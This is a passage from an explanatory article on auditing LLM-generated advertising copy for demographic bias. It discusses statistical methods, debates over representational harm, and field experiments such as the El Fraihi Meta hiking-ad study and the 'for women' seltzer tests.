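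When there are several wordings, the auditor should calculate the gap for each one and compute the standard error from those gaps, instead of pooling all the slogans. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Ten wordings may still be too few for this to work well. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have a real rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on small clustered datasets and found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

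### Comparing a model with other models

"Relative bias" also has a meaning unrelated to the savings-slogan study's score. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, use it for how far one model's answers differ from those of other models given the same questions. They treat the other models' consensus as a stand-in for the truth, since there is often no agreed unbiased answer. In one version, the score is the average embedding distance between the model's answers and the others'. In another, an LLM judge rates each answer for bias from 1 to 10, and the score is

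D = (1/N) × Σ_i |s_i − μ_i|

where s_i is the model's rating on question i, μ_i is the average rating of the other models, and N is the number of questions.

Comparing models with each other can reveal that one avoids a political topic the others discuss, without anyone writing an ideal answer first. But it can't detect a bias that all the models share. If every model used empowerment words in 30% of slogans for women and 15% of those for men, the comparison would show no difference between the models.

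The score also ignores direction, so a high score is a reason to read the answers. If the other models average 6 on the bias scale, a model that scores 2 and a model that scores 10 both get a D of 4, although the first is much less biased than the rest and the second is much more biased. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that the scores have no meaning in isolation, and they don't assume that any of the models is unbiased.

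Another option is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. It measures how closely each model's internal representations link each social group with positive and negative descriptions, then subtracts the original model's result from the fine-tuned model's. This difference correlated with changes in biased output in 15 of 18 settings.

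A bank that fine-tunes a model on its old advertisements could use this method to check whether the training strengthened any of these associations. But a shift of zero would mean only that the fine-tuned model was about as biased as the original. In some tests, the original model was already biased against a group, and fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced the bias.

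## Whether the differences affect audiences

Suppose an auditor finds empowerment words in 30 of 100 slogans for women and 10 of 100 general ones. The gap is well above the noise floor, but it doesn't show whether a woman who sees one of the slogans opens an account, feels patronised or scrolls past. Researchers disagree about whether anyone needs to know that before calling the difference harmful.

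### Whether harm requires an effect

The dispute is mostly about representational harm, which comes from how a text portrays a group. Allocational harm comes from how loans, jobs or other opportunities are distributed, so by definition it affects people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses both terms and argues that representational harms "can be damaging in their own right".

Researchers can be wrong about which differences matter to people, which is one reason to ask for evidence of an effect. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people whether Americans stereotypically associate everyday objects with women or men. Only 13 of the 80 objects counted as stereotypes for more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier research had treated their association with men as a stereotype.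 An auditor who relies on intuition could spend time removing a difference that no customer would mind.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 classification by Chien and Danks that defines representational harms as negative effects on people's psychological states, such as stress or how they feel about their own identity. Under this definition, a word count can show only a risk of harm.

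The opposing view is that a stereotype can be wrong or harmful even if it has no lasting effect on its audience. Beeghly, in *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, argues that stereotyping is wrong if it is either disrespectful or harmful. The disrespect in the line "even women can weld well" would then make it wrong even if every woman who read it laughed and forgot it. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, relay a similar argument that portraying Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm whether or not anyone bases a hiring decision on it.

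Corvi and colleagues define harm as an effect that doesn't depend on any reader's reaction. In their account, a system's output helps entrench a harmful social hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, and changes in what people believe or feel may come then or later. Oddly, this implies that a stereotyped slogan does some harm even if a marketer deletes it without reading it. It is hard to think of an experiment that could provide evidence against that claim.

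Even a very small effect could matter when the audience is large. If a slogan made one reader in 10,000 slightly less confident about investing, no ordinary experiment would detect it, but an audience of 50 million would include 5,000 such people. Switching models might not help. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models and found that 25% of the harmful associations it identified appeared in at least half of them. The overlap varies a lot by association, though, and only three of the models associated women with administrative jobs.

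The argument from scale also depends on effects, though it is often grouped with the view that stereotypes are harmful in themselves. Repeating a slogan 50 million times multiplies its effect on one reader, so if it has no effect on each reader, the total effect is zero. Only the argument from disrespect doesn't require the slogan to affect readers.

Wang and colleagues tested for both kinds of harm, using image search rather than ads. They showed 600 people a page of search results containing errors, such as photos of women that wrongly came up in a search for "oven". Stereotyped errors like this one made no statistically significant difference to people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour compared with other errors. In a separate study, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. Women rated the stereotyped errors about 1.1 points higher than neutral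 ones, while the difference for men was small enough to be due to chance.

The study found no measurable changes in belief or behaviour, but it did find that some participants felt demeaned, which some would count as a harm in itself. Wang and colleagues think the effects on beliefs may be too diffuse and long-term to detect in an experiment like theirs. They also warn against treating every report of harm as a reason to change a system, because men tended to object when the system wrongly found feminine items, such as lipstick, in photos of men.

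### A field test on Meta

In a study published in May 2026, El Fraihi and colleagues tested how people respond to tailored ads. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B wrote Facebook ads for 20 *Guardian* articles about cities, travel and culture. For each article, each model wrote a general ad and 12 tailored ones, one for each combination of the three strategies (an adapted tone, added themes and selective emphasis) and the four groups. That made 780 ads.

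GPT-4o rated the ads with added themes most persuasive, at 2.98 out of 5 on average, and those with an adapted tone least persuasive, at 2.79. El Fraihi and colleagues then chose the highest-scoring ads for only one of the articles, about hiking the GR20 trail in Corsica. The adapted-tone ad for women began "Women, escape the everyday!" and the one for older adults began "Fellow adventurers (55+)".

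They ran four tests in the United Kingdom, each aimed at one group. Every test compared five versions of the ad with the same image, budget and schedule, including one with no text. Each version reached between 482 and 816 people. This table shows the percentage who interacted with the ad, for example by liking, sharing, saving or commenting on it:

| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
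|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 26 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| General copy | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Adapted tone | 27 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Added themes | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Selective emphasis | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues concluded that tailoring did not consistently increase engagement. The only significant effect they report is that the adapted tone reduced engagement among older adults.

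That drop is hard to interpret. Older adults engaged less with the adapted-tone ad (14%) than with the general copy (19%), but about as much as with the image alone (13%). The published regression coefficients imply that, compared with the image alone, the adapted tone lowered the odds of engagement by about 40% for older men and 20% for older women, which the table doesn't show. The regression covers 12,586 people, nearly everyone the four tests reached, so it probably includes older people who saw the ads aimed at women or men, which might explain the mismatch.

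Compared directly with the general copy, the adapted tone had more mixed results. Engagement was 6 points higher for women and young adults, 2 points lower for men and 5 points lower for older adults. Each of the three larger gaps would pass the usual 5% threshold on its own, with p-values between about 0.01 and 0.02, but none passes a Bonferroni correction for the 12 comparisons between a tailored ad and the general copy. The evidence that an adapted tone puts older adults off is therefore about as strong as the evidence that it appeals to women.

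The test could also have missed effects that an advertiser would care about. With about 600 people per version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 7 points. It would usually have missed a true difference of 3 points.

Three features of the design make it hard to attribute any difference to tailoring:

- **The ads varied in quality.** GPT-4o had given the older adults' adapted-tone ad 3.21 overall, the lowest score of the 13 selected ads, and the general ad 3.90, the second highest. Older adults may have disliked a weak ad rather than an ad for older adults.
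- **The instructions varied too.** The prompt for tailored ads described the three strategies, while the prompt for general ads asked for something persuasive to a broad audience. Asking for the same strategies with a placebo audience would have shown how much the instructions mattered.
- **Meta didn't assign people to ads at random.** It split users into separate groups, but its delivery system still chose whom to show each ad within a group. As *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains, an auction picks the most valuable ad each time a user is due to see one. The older people who saw "Fellow adventurers (55+)" may therefore have differed from those who saw the general copy.

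For the last reason, El Fraihi and colleagues don't treat their results as estimates of how persuasive the wording is. The results show how the ads performed under the conditions an advertiser would face. Engagement also differs from persuasion, because a comment complaining about an ad counts as much as a like.

Advertisers may still have a reason to tailor copy, because cost doesn't always follow engagement. For older adults, the adapted-tone ad cost €0.16 per interaction and the general copy €0.15. That gap is much smaller than their engagement rates would suggest, partly because the adapted-tone ad reached 718 people and the general copy 580. In Meta's simulations, a tailored version was the most likely to be cheapest per interaction in all four groups. A company that looks only at cost could choose tailored copy that its customers don't respond to any better.

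### What people preferred when asked

El Fraihi and colleagues also surveyed 800 people, 200 from each group, outside Meta's delivery system. Each person saw the general ad and the three ads tailored to their group, then chose the one they found most appealing or said they had no preference. The percentages were:

| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General copy | 41.8 | 41.8 | 36.6 | 14.5 |
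| Adapted tone | 13.4 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Added themes | 16.4 | 16.9 | 20.3 | 28.5 |
| Selective emphasis | 20.9 | 23.4 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| No preference | 7.5 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 17.0 |

Women, men and young adults chose the general copy more often than any single tailored ad. The three tailored ads split the rest of the vote, so this doesn't show that most of them disliked tailoring. Among women, 50.7% chose a tailored ad. Random choice among the four ads would have produced 75%, so the general copy was still unusually popular. It was also one of the best ads by GPT-4o's scores, and its popularity might have had little to do with its audience.

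The survey and field test results differ in places. In the survey, women were three times as likely to choose the general copy as the adapted tone, but on Meta the adapted tone had higher engagement. Survey participants saw the ads together, which makes it obvious that some ads target a group, while someone scrolling through Facebook sees only one ad at a time.

If the field results are right, older adults also misjudged one another. When asked which ad would appeal most to people like them, 37.5% chose the adapted tone, but only 22.5% liked it best themselves. A marketer who tested copy by asking older people what their peers like might choose the ad that did worse in the field than the general copy.

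### Who the platform showed the ads to

Wording can affect people who never read it, because platforms use an ad's content to predict who will engage with it. To test this, El Fraihi and colleagues ran the hiking ads again without choosing an audience, so that Meta could show them to adults of any age or gender in the United Kingdom. They ran 30 identical copies of each ad at the same time for 12 hours and compared the audiences with those for the image alone. These are the median percentages over the 30 copies:

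| Group the ad was written for | Share measured | Image only | Adapted tone | Added themes | Selective emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 62.7 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| Men | Men | 62.7 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 18–24 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Aged 55+ | Aged 55+ | 14.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |

The adapted-tone ad for women cut the male share of the audience by 8 points without reducing the number of men who saw it. The ad reached more people in total than the image alone. Applying the median shares to those totals gives about 2,490 men, up from 2,350, and about 2,090 women, up from 1,400.

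Tailoring backfired for older adults. Adapting the tone and adding themes each cut their share of the audience from 14.1% to about 8%. The same calculation suggests that their number also fell, from about 530 to 390, even though both ads reached over 1,000 more people in total than the image did.

El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system already rated the article a poor match for older people, and that the new wording made it seem relevant to even fewer users. They didn't test this explanation, and it is unclear which words were responsible. The adapted-tone ad mentioned "55+", but the ad with added themes was about rediscovering the thrill of adventure and never referred to age.

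The baseline was an image with no text, not the general copy, so some of these shifts could come from adding any text. But that can't explain the whole pattern, because the selective-emphasis ad for older adults also had text and their share stayed at 14.7%. The male shares for the adapted-tone ads aimed at men and women also differ by almost 10 points, and that comparison doesn't depend on the baseline.

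The significance tests are less clear. The share for the young adults' ad with added themes rose by almost 5 points, but the paper reports no significant effect. It reports smaller shifts for women as significant. A two-proportion test on the published figures for the young adults' ad gives a z of about 4.4, far above the usual threshold for significance. The paper's tests may have used overall shares rather than the published medians.

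A bank could have the same problem with an offer for customers over 55. If it set no target age and an adapted tone had the same effect as in this experiment, about 8.1% of the people who saw the ad would be over 55, compared with 14.1% for the image alone. Choosing an age range might not fully solve this, because Meta's automated audience tool treats the advertiser's choices as suggestions. Customers who missed the offer could not object to its wording because they would never have seen the ad. This would be closer to allocational than representational harm, and an audit that only counted words would not detect it.

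Stereotyped wording may also affect who sees an ad, even when the ad doesn't name a group. Rathee, Banker and colleagues (2023) ran field experiments on several platforms for *Algorithms propagate gender bias in the marketplace* and found that ads containing negative traits such as "impulsive" were more likely to reach women than men. People then reinforced the pattern by clicking on the ads. Both studies suggest that an auditor should check who sees the copy as well as what it contains. However, El Fraihi and colleagues' delivery results come from one hiking article on one company's platforms, and delivery systems change often.

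### Copy that names its audience

Two sets of experiments by marketing researchers suggest that openly naming a group can put its members off. In the more recent set, Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia (*Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting*, 2025) advertised a hard seltzer on Facebook to American women aged 21 to 44. One version of the ad had the line "We thought you should be the first to know." The other began "You're a woman" and described the drink as "for women". The click-through rate was 1.39% for the first version and 0.86% for the second, a 38% drop.

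They then repeated the test and added a vitamin drink containing nutrients common in women's multivitamins:

| Product | Without a named audience | "For women" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard seltzer | 0.93% | 0.74% |
| Vitamin seltzer | 0.68% | 0.68% |

Naming women again reduced clicks for the hard seltzer, this time by 20%, but made no difference for the vitamin drink. This fits the view that the kind of difference matters. Women may accept an ad "for women" if the product gives a reason for it, just as a retirement date is a reason to address a savings slogan to people over 60.

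Shaddy and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook's test isn't truly random. They argue that the second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem, because uneven delivery could explain the result only if it affected the hard seltzer ads and not the vitamin ads. That is possible, since Facebook may predict clicks differently for alcohol and vitamins, but the result is still stronger evidence than the first test alone.

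In related surveys, people rated demographic targeting as less fair than advertising to everyone, and women did so even when they were the targeted group. Marketers may not expect this reaction. Shaddy and colleagues asked 164 MBA students, who did not consider demographic targeting any less fair.

The other set of experiments concerned product labels. Kim, Barasz and colleagues found in *Calculators for Women* (2023) that appeals to identity drive customers away when they evoke a stereotype about a marginalised group. According to *Calculators for women?*, a summary of the research by the business school Esade, women were half as likely to choose a calculator labelled "for women" as the same calculator without the label.

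These findings seem to conflict with the result for the Corsican hiking ad, where the version that began "Women," got more engagement from women than the general copy did. But Shaddy and colleagues counted clicks, while El Fraihi and colleagues counted any interaction. The products, countries and wording also differed. An invitation to "escape the everyday" may be more appealing than a drink marketed to women for no obvious reason.

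People wrote the seltzer ads and calculator labels, which explicitly named their audience. Many of the differences that auditors find in models' copy are subtler, such as a warmer tone or fewer hedges. A woman who reads a slightly warmer slogan can't tell that men get a different one, so the seltzer results don't show how she would react.

An advertiser with its own website could test whether the differences affect women's responses by taking the slogans a model wrote for women and for men, removing the group names, and showing each female visitor one of the two sets at random. The advertiser, not a platform's delivery system, would control who saw which set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in click-through from 1.0% to 0.9%, the advertiser would have to show each set to about 150,000 women.
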